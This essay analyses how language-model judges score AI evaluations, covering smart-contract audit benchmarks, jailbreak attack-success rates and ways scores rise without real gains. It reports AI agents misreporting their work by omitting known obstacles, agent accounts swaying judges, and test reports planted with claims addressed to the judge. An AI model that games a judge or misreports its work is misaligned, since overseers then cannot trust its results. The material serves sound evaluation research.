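
Peng and colleagues suggest that detection benefits from a broad understanding of code, and exploitation from precision in constructing transactions. They may be right, but most configurations ran only once and Exploit mode has few tasks, so chance could explain some of the differences. The disagreement between the two modes also isn't evidence that the judge was wrong, because an agent can describe a flaw correctly and fail to exploit it, and the modes don't cover the same vulnerabilities.

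The gap was wider on new material. About 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025, so models may have seen the published audits in training. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested had been released. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 for which it received a verdict, but five agents failed to carry out a single profitable attack in 110 attempts. The researchers say this contradicts the original study's conclusion that finding vulnerabilities is the main obstacle for agents. The new test was also harder, since agents had to make a profit on a copy of a live blockchain within six hours.

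All these scores are now out of date. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% in Detect mode, and 80.8% with access to a library of 83 "skills", which are files of auditing instructions. As scores rise, it matters more whether the judge's acceptances are correct.

### The test of the judge

Peng and colleagues tested three judges on altered audit reports, following a method from the original study. GPT-5 rewrote the human auditors' reports in three ways. It made small changes that left the vulnerability correctly identified, which a judge should accept. It made larger changes so that the report no longer identified the vulnerability, which a judge should reject. The last set consisted of incorrect reports that opened with a claim, addressed to the judge, that the findings were correct. Each set contained 120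 cases. The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion:

| Judge | Valid reports accepted | Incorrect reports accepted | Incorrect reports with a claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 (96.9–100%) | 3 (0.9–7.1%) | 4 (1.3–8.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 (96.9–100%) | 1 (0.1–4.6%) | 1 (0.1–4.6%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 (96.9–100%) | 1 (0.1–4.6%) | 1 (0.1–4.6%) |

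None of the judges under-credited a valid report. The paper lists their results on these reports as 100% "under-credit", but that figure is the share they accepted. It also reports the newer judges' specificity, 99.2% (119 out of 120), as their accuracy.

These are good results, and they rule out a judge that accepts almost anything. They don't show that the newer judges are better than GPT-5, which differed from them in only two cases on the ordinary incorrect reports. If the judges were equally good, two differences would both favour the same judge half the time.

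The one incorrect report that all three judges accepted may have been correct. Peng and colleagues think GPT-5 didn't alter it enough, so it still resembled the real vulnerability. If so, the newer judges made no errors on the remaining 119, and their over-credit rate on such reports is probably below about 3%. Such a mislabelling is possible because the test took its labels from the instructions given to GPT-5, not from an expert who had read the resulting reports.

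A larger problem is that the altered reports may not resemble what real agents write. Human auditors wrote the originals, and GPT-5, one of the judges, altered them. Agents make other kinds of mistakes. They may name the right function but the wrong cause, combine two flaws into one, or describe a problem so vaguely that it could be several things. The valid reports may also have been easy to match, because they stayed close to the description the judge compared them with. An agent that finds the same flaw by a different route may describe it in terms the judge doesn't recognise.

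The judge's overall error rate depends on how common such near misses are. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 15% of near misses and 1% of all other wrong answers. If 10% of the vulnerabilities that an agent missed have a near miss in its report, the over-credit rate is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 2.4%. If 30% do, the rate is 5.2%. A more capable agent may well produce more near misses because it looks in the right place more often, so the same judge could over-credit it at a higher rate.

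Peng and colleagues also cite the test as confirmation that the choice of judge doesn't affect the rankings, but it can't confirm this because they ran the three judges on the altered reports, not on the agents' own. An over-credit rate of 2.5% would give an agent that truly missed 85 vulnerabilities about two extra matches. Two extra matches would hardly change the leader's score (a later section calculates the correction), but they could change the order of the 18 configurations ranked below the top eight, whose scores spanned only 14 vulnerabilities, with many tied or one apart.

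A better test would use the agents' reports. Experts could label a few hundred pairs, each with a known vulnerability and a report, and include as many near misses as they can find. They would need to weight the results, since near misses would be more common in the sample than in the full set.

### False alarms cost nothing

Even with a perfect judge, the Detect score measures only recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent finds. A report with 40 correct findings and no false alarms gets the same score as a report with the same 40 and 400 false alarms. A longer report also has more chances to match a known vulnerability by accident (see the section on how scores rise without better performance).

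Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, show that recall alone can be misleading. They planted two mistakes in each of 20 working contracts and had a language model review the code. It caught 65% of the mistakes, which would be a respectable score on a recall-only benchmark, but it also flagged 80% of the contracts the researchers had left alone. When the model had to back each finding with an executable proof, false alarms fell to 40%, but it caught only 30% of the mistakes.

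The detectors tested on EVMbench report many more findings than the number of known vulnerabilities they match. Gao and colleagues define disclosure precision as the number of known vulnerabilities matched divided by the number of findings reported. It ranged from 8.5% to 34.5% across their configurations. Without skills, GPT-5.5 reported 274 findings and matched 79 vulnerabilities, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenCode, an open-source agent framework, reported 387 and matched 34. A developer would have to read about 11 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's findings for each match, compared with three or four of GPT-5.5's. The Detect score counts only the matches, so extra findings don't lower it.

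Publishing the number of findings beside the score is a simple improvement. Simecek and colleagues also merge findings that describe the same problem before counting them. In their tests, detectors produced 3.4 distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered. Giving the detectors a short briefing about the code raised this to 4.1 with little gain in recall. They cap each scan at five findings, which limits how much a detector can gain by reporting more.

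### True findings that nobody listed

Under EVMbench's rule, unmatched findings neither add nor subtract points. Subtracting points could penalize an agent for finding a real vulnerability, because the answer list contains only what human auditors found in a limited time. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether an additional issue reported by an agent is a false positive or a real vulnerability that the auditors missed.

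A project might have ten listed vulnerabilities and five that nobody has found. A detector might report 20 findings: six of the listed vulnerabilities, four of the unlisted ones and ten false alarms.

| | Using the list | Using the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6/10 = 60% | 10/15 = 67% |
| Precision | 6/20 = 30% | 10/20 = 50% |

The incomplete list of known vulnerabilities distorts measured precision more than recall here. Penalizing unmatched findings would penalize some of the detector's most valuable work, since developers don't know about the vulnerabilities that auditors missed. Simecek and colleagues therefore don't call unmatched findings false positives, and they report no precision.

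The figures from Gao and colleagues have the same ambiguity. With skills, GPT-5.5 reported 293 findings and matched 97 known vulnerabilities, a disclosure precision of 33%. If half of the other 196 findings were real, the true precision would be about 67%. Unmerged duplicates also lower the measured precision, because two findings about the same known vulnerability count once in the numerator and twice in the denominator.

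Experts could narrow this range by checking a random sample of the unmatched findings. If they examined 50 of the 196 and confirmed ten, they would estimate that 20% of the unmatched findings, or about 39, were real, and that precision was about 46%. A working exploit can also confirm an unlisted finding without a judge. But a failed exploit doesn't make a finding false, because some real vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, as the 110 failed attempts on recent attacks show.

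Susan and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing every contract that has a defect with an almost identical one that doesn't. If a detector reports the defect in both, its report on the second contract is a false alarm, even if that contract has other flaws. They can therefore calculate a false-positive rate as well as recall, but only for the planted defects, and someone has to construct the pairs.

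Evaluators can also weight vulnerabilities by their importance. EVMbench's second Detect measure adds up the prize money that auditors originally won for each vulnerability, which makes individual verdicts matter much more. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 47 matches to 50 when it had access to skills, but its award nearly doubled, from about $39,000 to $76,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenCode went from 34 matches to 31, and its award fell from about $43,000 to under $3,000. Wrongly accepting or rejecting one vulnerability with a large prize can change the award more than a real difference between agents would.

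### Variation between runs

A detector may find a vulnerability in one run and miss it in another run on the same code. Its score then changes even if the judge makes no mistakes, so evaluators have to distinguish this variation from the judge's errors.

Runs with similar totals can match different vulnerabilities. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without skills three times and got 79, 79 and 78 matches. The two runs with 79 matches earned 49.7% and 64.3% of the available prize money, so they can't have matched the same vulnerabilities. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ten identical scans of the same code. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the scans flagged 243 different places in the code, but only 56 of these appeared in all ten.

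Chance differences between runs can also look like an effect of whatever the researchers changed. Gao and colleagues conclude that skills improved the Detect score for all four of the leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, which went from 62 matches to 64. But Opus never opened a skill in any of the 40 audits and saw only the skills' names and descriptions, so its gain is more likely to be chance. Chance is also the more likely explanation for the losses of two and three matches in two DeepSeek configurations that never opened a skill. GPT-5.5 used skills in every audit and gained between 16 and 22 matches in three repeated comparisons, which chance can't plausibly explain.

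The largest study of this variation is *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers at the security company AISLE ran 50 models ten times each on 50 CVEs, for 25,000 trials in total. They deliberately chose CVEs that models detect on some runs and miss on others, so the results show how unstable detection can be but don't measure its typical instability. The strongest model would be expected to find 26.7 of the 50 CVEs in a single run.

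The results varied more than they would if the runs were independent and had fixed odds. The researchers model this extra variation with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the odds themselves vary. They estimated its parameter κ, which is lower when the odds vary more, at about 6.8. Under the usual definition of κ, a detector that finds a flaw half the time on average would miss it five times in a row in 7.7% of cases, compared with 3.1% for independent runs. Repeating a scan therefore helps less than it would if the runs were independent.

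Using different models can help more than repeating scans with one. An 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 CVEs cost $41 with repeated scans by the strongest model, and less than $1 with a mixture of cheap models. The advantage was smaller in HoF-Bench, where one pass by each of four models found 68 of the 95 CVEs on average, and four passes by the best single model found 65. AISLE built both benchmarks and sells AI-based vulnerability detection, though it has published the data and run records for HoF-Bench.

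A judge's errors can look like variation in the detector. In HoF-Bench, 62% of the combinations of model, CVE and test condition that succeeded at least once did not succeed in all four passes. If a detector reported a flaw correctly in every pass and the judge accepted each report with 90% probability, the judge would accept all four reports only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). About a third of these reliable detections would therefore look unreliable. Nobody has checked the HoF-Bench judge against human verdicts, so its errors may explain some of the 62%.

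Errors also accumulate when an evaluator counts a vulnerability as found if the judge reports a match in any run. With an over-credit rate of 2.5% and independent errors, a vulnerability that the detector always misses has a 9.6% chance of at least one false match in four runs, and 22% in ten. Repeated scans will find more real vulnerabilities, but they will also produce more false matches.

Evaluators can separate the two sources by repeating each step on its own:

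- **Judge the same report several times.** The code and the report stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the judge.
- **Run the detector several times and judge each report once.** The score now varies because of both. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up, so subtracting the judge's variance leaves the detector's.
- **Have experts label some of the reports.** Repetition can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, such as always accepting the right function with the wrong cause.

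For example, suppose repeated judging of one report gives scores with a standard deviation of 1 vulnerability, and repeated runs give a standard deviation of 3. The detector's own standard deviation is then √(9 − 1), or about 2.8. More judging would do little to steady the score, so the evaluator should spend the money on more runs.

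## Judging whether an attack on a model succeeded

In safety red-teaming, the language model is the system under audit, whereas in a smart-contract audit it searches software for flaws. Testers try to make the model produce output that its developer forbids, such as help with a cyberattack. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts scored as successful. A large test produces more replies than people can read, so a language-model judge usually decides which attempts succeeded. The attack success rate is then a raw score, and the judge's errors can raise or lower it even when the tested model's behaviour stays the same.

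Important claims can depend on such a score. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI, using 1,000 randomly assembled techniques for getting past safeguards. It called a technique universal if its success rate was above 75% in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It found 63 universal techniques against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

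A technique that worked 80% of the time would score only 72%, and miss that threshold, if the evaluator overlooked one success in ten. Timm and colleagues compared their evaluator with human labels and found 84 disagreements, of which 74 were missed successes and ten were false alarms. When people relabelled the 84 cases blind, they confirmed 58 of the misses and eight of the false alarms, so the first human label was apparently wrong in the other 18. Errors like these probably can't explain a gap between 63 and zero, but they could change the count for Grok.

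### What counts as a success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

Judges can disagree because some assess whether the model did what the request asked, while others assess whether its reply could cause harm. In one test, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a harmless parody.

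To measure the effect of such differences, Wan and colleagues had eight evaluators score the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and found that the attack had succeeded in 4.2% of cases for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some of the variation came from the cutoff for success. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and its ratings gave a success rate of 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as success, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

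Some researchers score one reply to each harmful request, while others collect hundreds and count the attack as successful if any reply complies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. If a model complies 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one success in 98% of cases.

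When an attack is tried repeatedly and one accepted reply counts as success, the judge's wrong acceptances accumulate, as they do over repeated audit scans. If the errors are independent, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies would produce a 98% success rate after about 400 attempts per request, even against a model that refused every time.

### Four judges, four success rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, shows how far judges can disagree about the same replies. It is separate from the smart-contract study by Gao, Zhong and colleagues. It uses 596 replies from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three people labeled each reply, and a majority rated 270 of them (45%) harmful.

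One of the four judges was HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained specifically to recognise harmful replies. The other three were small general-purpose models that answered yes or no. Their precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) determine how many replies each accepted:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies accepted | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
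| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |

The last column follows from the number of successes that the judge correctly accepts, which we can calculate in two ways. It is the recall multiplied by the number of true successes, and it is also the precision multiplied by the number of replies accepted. Setting these equal and dividing by the total number of replies gives:

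judged rate = true rate × recall / precision

The HarmBench classifier would report an attack success rate of 53%, which is the true rate of 45.3% multiplied by its recall (0.974) and divided by its precision (0.835). A judge reports the right rate when its precision and recall are equal, even if both are poor, because its false positives and false negatives then cancel. Qwen2.5-3B has higher precision than the classifier but misses 94% of the harmful replies, so a developer who relied on it would think the safeguards were nearly perfect.

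Gao recommends that papers also report the success rate multiplied by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but doesn't restore successes that the judge missed. It works well for the classifier, lowering its figure from 53% to 44%, but it also lowers Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4% to 7.9%, which is even further from the true rate.

Precision also changes with the true success rate. The classifier wrongly accepted 52 of the 326 harmless replies, or 16%. With the same error rates, it would report a 20% success rate for a model that complied only 5% of the time. Multiplying that 20% by 0.835 would reduce it to 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

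The three general judges had at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so their low recall is weak evidence of how a leading model with a careful rubric would perform. The classifier had an advantage because Gao tested it on the data that HarmBench's developers had assembled to validate it. Gao also stress-tested all four judges and found that each could miss harm that people still saw.

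### Near chance on difficult replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at ICML in 2026, raises broader doubts about judges. In it, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers validate judges on one kind of material and then use them on another. They describe three sources of distribution shift:

- **Attack shift:** an attack can distort the model's output, so that it no longer resembles the harmful replies the judge learned to recognise.
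- **Model shift:** models write in different styles, and a judge tested on one may do worse on another.
- **Data shift:** some harms are harder to recognise than others. Subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence.

The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and tested four open models with five methods, one of which repeated the request unaltered. People graded 6,642 of the replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Replies graded 3 or above counted as harmful, even if their instructions wouldn't have worked. Four judges then scored the replies.

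For one comparison, the researchers used 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1's replies to unaltered requests, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The judges' average accuracy over all 100 requests was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

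Moving a judge's pass mark would not have helped much. On Llama's replies, the probability that JailJudge, one of the four judges, scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. This probability is a common measure of how well a judge separates two groups, and 0.5 is chance.

These errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the attack with the highest judged success rate had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to accept a harmless reply. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of accepted replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, five accepted replies will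 include at least one harmful reply 83% of the time. The gain will be smaller if the judge makes the same mistake on every reply to a request.

The judges faced an unusually difficult set of replies. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, first scored all the output, and people labelled only the replies it had accepted. StrongREJECT had therefore already misjudged every harmless reply in the set. Judges often make the same mistakes. In this study, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong. Their near-chance accuracy was therefore measured on replies that had already passed one judge, and they would do much better on a set that included plain refusals.

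It is unclear how often StrongREJECT itself was wrong. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what those counts give. It also reports that higher grades were rarer, so most of the replies were probably harmless. If so, almost four in five of the labelled replies that StrongREJECT had accepted were harmless.

### How high agreement and poor judging can both be true

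Other researchers report much better results. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general models as judges with five kinds of prompt. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.96 against human labels. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, one of the judges in the *Coin Flip* study, agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies (kappa 0.90).

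The tasks were different. Biskupski and Kleber used 534 items, about evenly split between the two verdicts. One person labelled the items. Only 34 concerned attacks on a model's safeguards. The others asked, for example, whether two sentences meant the same thing or whether a reply could damage a brand. The 0.96 is an average over all these tasks and the best result from many combinations, so it gives little information about how well GPT-4o judges attacks.

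Qwen2.5-7B performed very differently in this study and in Gao's. It had an F1 score of 0.29 in Gao's test. In Biskupski and Kleber's preliminary round, it averaged at least 0.85, the minimum for a model of its size to advance. Biskupski and Kleber asked for an explanation as well as a verdict, whereas Gao asked for a single word and had the model judge replies from a wide range of attacks. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, but nobody has tested them separately.

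Easy cases can also keep agreement high. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted another ten. They disagreed about the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes in the human labels. Here are three of the evaluators, with a judge that rejects everything for comparison:

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures accepted |
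|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 92.3% | 35 | 45 |
| Rejects everything | 95.4% | 48 | 0 |

The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 97.4% of replies but missed 44% of the successful attacks. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, agreed with the labels less often than a judge that marked every attack as failed would have.

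As with near misses in audit reports, a judge's measured agreement with experts depends on how many of the replies are difficult. A judge that is right on 99% of easy replies and 55% of difficult ones would agree with experts about 90% of the time if a fifth of the replies were difficult, but only 55% of the time if all of them were. The second figure is a better guide to the reliability of a reported success rate when true successes are rare, because the count then depends on a few disputed replies.

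Human labelers and automated judges also disagree partly because they define success differently. In the *Coin Flip* study, people counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions were useless, but the HarmBench classifier requires an unambiguous example of the requested content. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be correct under its own definition. Human labels can also differ between studies, so a judge that matches one set closely may match another poorly.

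Judges and people can agree closely even when the sample contains few easy refusals. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests defences for agents, defines success for each attack as a specific effect visible in the record of the run, so an agent only reading malicious content doesn't count. In a manual check of equal numbers of accepted and rejected attacks, the researchers' verdicts matched those of the two judges in 94% and 98% of cases.

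### Error rates that change with the model under test

Chouldechova and colleagues show that two equally vulnerable models can get different scores even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, attacks on each model succeed half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the replies, but the expected success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates of error would produce that result:

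| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judged success rate | 46% | 60% |

To reveal the problem, evaluators would have to publish sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

In Wan and colleagues' Llama results, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 (77%) but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3 (38%). Most of those it missed for Llama 3 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. It therefore put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI Moderation ranked the models the other way, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, largely because it flagged refusals in which Llama 3 mentioned bombs or other weapons.

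The human labels showed little difference between the models, and six of the eight evaluators scored them within a point of each other. The gap found by the HarmBench classifier could also be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, a researcher who had used only one of those two evaluators could have published either conclusion, depending on which one they chose.

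A model's style can cause similar problems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found the opposite error. The share of harmful replies that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points after small changes that didn't affect the replies' safety. A new model with a different style could therefore appear safer or less safe than the old one even if it complies just as often.

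Some researchers argue that a judge's errors make their results conservative. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* concludes that its defences work at least as well as reported, because all five of Llama Guard 3's errors on the 97 replies were false successes. This is reasonable for the success rate that remains after a defence, but the defence may have reduced that rate by less than reported. Suppose the judged rate falls from 60% to 10%. If a third of the judged successes before the defence were false and none were afterwards, the true rate fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 30 points instead of 50.

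Judge errors can also vary between conditions without affecting the conclusion. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares four versions of an attack that uses images. Its researchers had a person label 250 replies, with extra ones from near the judge's pass mark, where a small change in score reverses the verdict. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across the four versions. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have moved the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, too little to change the order of the main results. This check is useful because it tests the comparison the paper makes, and not only the judge's average accuracy. (A later section explains what shifting error rates do to statistical corrections.)

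### Should evaluators drop requests that are hard to judge?

Schwinn and colleagues propose ReliableBench, a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges were most often right, with an average accuracy of 70%. As with DeepRed's choice of judge, some of the improvement is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy, and the balanced set averages only about 27 replies per request.

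Even if it is all real, the smaller benchmark measures attack success only on requests that are easy to judge. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of those 41 requests and 40% of the 59 that are hard to judge. The overall success rate is about 28%, but the smaller benchmark would give 10% even with a perfect judge. A developer could also improve the score by strengthening safeguards only against the kinds of harm that judges recognise easily. Schwinn and colleagues themselves warn that current evaluations may favour such harms and overlook subtler ones, and dropping the difficult requests would make this bias worse.

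ReliableBench is better suited to comparing attacks than to describing how safe a model is. If one attack beats another on these 41 requests, judge error is a less likely explanation than it would be on all 100. To describe the model's safety, evaluators could keep all 100 requests, use the judge on the 41 that are easy to judge, and have people label a random sample of replies to the other 59. In the example above, weighting the two results by 41 and 59 would recover the 28%.

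The researchers' other proposal, JudgeStressTest, is a set of 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label. It is a sensible test for new judges, but it is likely to contain a high share of wrong human labels, because a judge that correctly rejects a mislabelled reply is marked wrong. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set were wrong, about 137 replies would be mislabelled, and many of them could be among the 971. The set is small enough that a second round of expert labelling would be worth the cost.

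Some requests may be hard to judge only because nobody has defined success precisely. For a request like "Write propaganda", the judge must decide how persuasive or misleading a reply has to be, and two experts might disagree. A rubric could have the judge check whether the reply makes a specific false claim and presents it as fact. Evaluators could try writing similarly precise criteria for the 59 excluded requests before concluding that they are too hard to judge.

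## How scores rise without better performance

An attack's judged success rate can depend on the judge even when the replies are identical, so an evaluator who switches to a more generous judge will report a higher rate for the same model. This is an example of gaming, which means any change that raises the expected judged score without changing true performance.

### What counts as gaming

Suppose the 100 items in the first section's example are runs by an agent. The judge accepts 36 of the 40 successes and 18 of the 60 failures, for a raw score of 54%. A new version of the agent also succeeds in 40 runs but describes its work more confidently. The judge still accepts 36 successes but now accepts 24 failures, so the score rises to 60% although the agent is no better at breaking in.

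The original 18 wrong acceptances weren't caused by gaming. If the judge's error rates stay the same, both versions get the same wrong score on average, and that score rises only if the agent improves.

Gaming can even make a score more accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and the judge never accepts a failure but overlooks 4 of the successes because the logs are hard to follow. The score is 36%. If a new version of the agent also succeeds 40 times but writes clearer logs, the judge may recognise all 40. The score of 40% is then correct, but the 4-point increase doesn't mean the agent got better at hacking.

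The definition does not require intent. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, gives an example from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range where METR had only 14 samples, all on publicly known topics. The post argues that a developer could therefore raise its model's result, "sometimes inadvertently". This could happen, for instance, if customers wanted a model that was good at similar tasks. One reader agreed that single measurements were easy to game but replied that the overall trend was much harder to dispute, because it rested on six years of results and on other datasets.

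Scores can rise in this way by four routes:

| Route | Who causes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account sways the judge | The agent, or the developer who trained it | The description of the work |
| The scoring rule rewards volume | The designer of the rule | The number of chances to get credit |
| The evaluator keeps the best result | The evaluator | The choice of judge or run |
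| The agent takes an unintended route | The agent, through a gap that the task's designer left | The way the agent reaches the checked outcome |

### When the agent's account sways the judge

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that language-model judges wrongly accepted more failed runs when only the agents' stated reasoning changed. It calls for judges that check an agent's claims against observable evidence.

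An agent can influence the verdict without lying. It may wrongly believe that a login worked, or it may leave something out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A judge that relied on such reports could rate the newer models' work higher even if it was no better. Checking the claims in a report wouldn't reveal an obstacle that the report never mentions.

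Evaluators can deal with this by separating the evidence that the agent wrote from the evidence that the environment recorded. The software that runs the agent should label each entry in the log as it records it:

| Entry in the log | Source | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, plans and closing message | Agent | What the agent claimed |
| Commands | Agent | What the agent tried |
| Output of a program that the agent wrote | Both | Little, unless another source confirms it |
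| The target's replies, its own logs and its final state | Environment | What happened |

The third row is easy to mislabel because the output comes back from the environment even though the agent decided what the program would print. Labeling must also come before any summary of the kind CTFJudge and DeepRed use, because a summary can mix the agent's claims with the environment's records.

The evaluator can then have the same judge grade each run twice, once with the agent's reasoning, plans and reports and once without them. The commands stay in both times, because the judge needs them to make sense of the target's replies. Here is how the results might look for two versions of an agent:

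| | Accepted with the agent's account | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 53% |
| New version | 58% | 54% |
| Apparent gain | 8 points | 1 point |

The old version lost 3 points for admitting its difficulties. The new version mentioned fewer of them and gained 4 points from how it described its work. These differences in description account for 7 of the 8 points of apparent gain.

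This comparison shows how much the account affects the verdict, but not which verdict is right. The account may contain the only evidence of a real success. In the capture-the-flag runs that Milner and colleagues analysed, 127 flags appeared only in the agent's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of them, remembered nine from its training and guessed one. Another had leaked from the run's own context, and the reviewers couldn't settle the last. A judge that never saw the reasoning would have had little basis for crediting the 115.

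Experts therefore need to read the runs on which the judge's verdicts with and without the account differ. These are usually a small part of the set, so reading them takes much less work than labelling every run. But experts who read only these runs will miss the errors that the judge makes in both cases, such as failing to notice a forbidden address in a command.

### When longer reports score better

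GPT-5 wrongly accepted 2.5% of the incorrect audit reports in the EVMbench grader test. Imagine that the same rate applied to every finding in a report, so that each wrong finding had a 2.5% chance of getting credit for a particular vulnerability that the detector had missed. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match in n findings is:

1 − (1 − 0.025)^n

With ten findings, this comes to 22%, the same as for ten repeated scans. The effect on the score can be large. The next table shows a detector that truly finds 30% of the known vulnerabilities and adds different numbers of wrong findings to its report:

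| Wrong findings in the report | Chance of accidental credit for a missed vulnerability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 22% | 46% |
| 20 | 40% | 58% |
| 40 | 64% | 75% |

These figures are probably too high for a real benchmark. The grader test measured whole reports, so the rate for a single finding should be lower, and most wrong findings concern code unrelated to the missed vulnerability. The judge's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If ten findings all repeat one misconception, the judge may treat them all alike, and in the extreme case the chance of at least one error stays at 2.5%. However the errors are related, that chance can't exceed 25%, the sum of the ten separate chances.

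Each accidental match is an ordinary error by the judge. Scores can be gamed because longer reports have more chances of such a match and the scoring rule doesn't penalize false alarms. A detector's developer may not intend to exploit this. A developer who wants to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible will report every suspicion, which is the right choice for some customers.

An evaluator can estimate how often a judge gives credit by accident, without needing experts, by having it compare a report on one project with the known vulnerabilities of another. Every match is then wrong, except in the rare case where the two projects share code. Plotting these false matches against the number of findings in each report shows whether longer reports get more of them.

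The mismatched pairs will underestimate the problem, however, because they contain few near misses, such as the wrong findings about the right project that often name the right function. To measure those errors, an expert could remove the correct findings from a sample of reports and have the judge grade the remaining findings, since any credit it then gives is accidental.

Evaluators can also limit the number of findings directly, as Simecek and colleagues did by capping each scan at five. A cap works less well against vague findings, because one broad statement about poor access control can resemble several known vulnerabilities and have as many chances of a match as several narrow findings.

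### When the evaluator keeps the best result

An evaluator has to choose a judge, a prompt, a number of runs and which results to publish. If they make these choices after seeing the scores, the published score will tend to be too high, because the best-looking result is often partly due to luck.

Imagine 26 systems, the number of configurations that Peng and colleagues tested in EVMbench's Detect mode. All have a true score of 50%, and random variation gives each measured score a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of them will score about 58% on average, although it is no better than the others. For n equal systems with normally distributed noise, the expected excess is:

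excess of the best = c_n × σ

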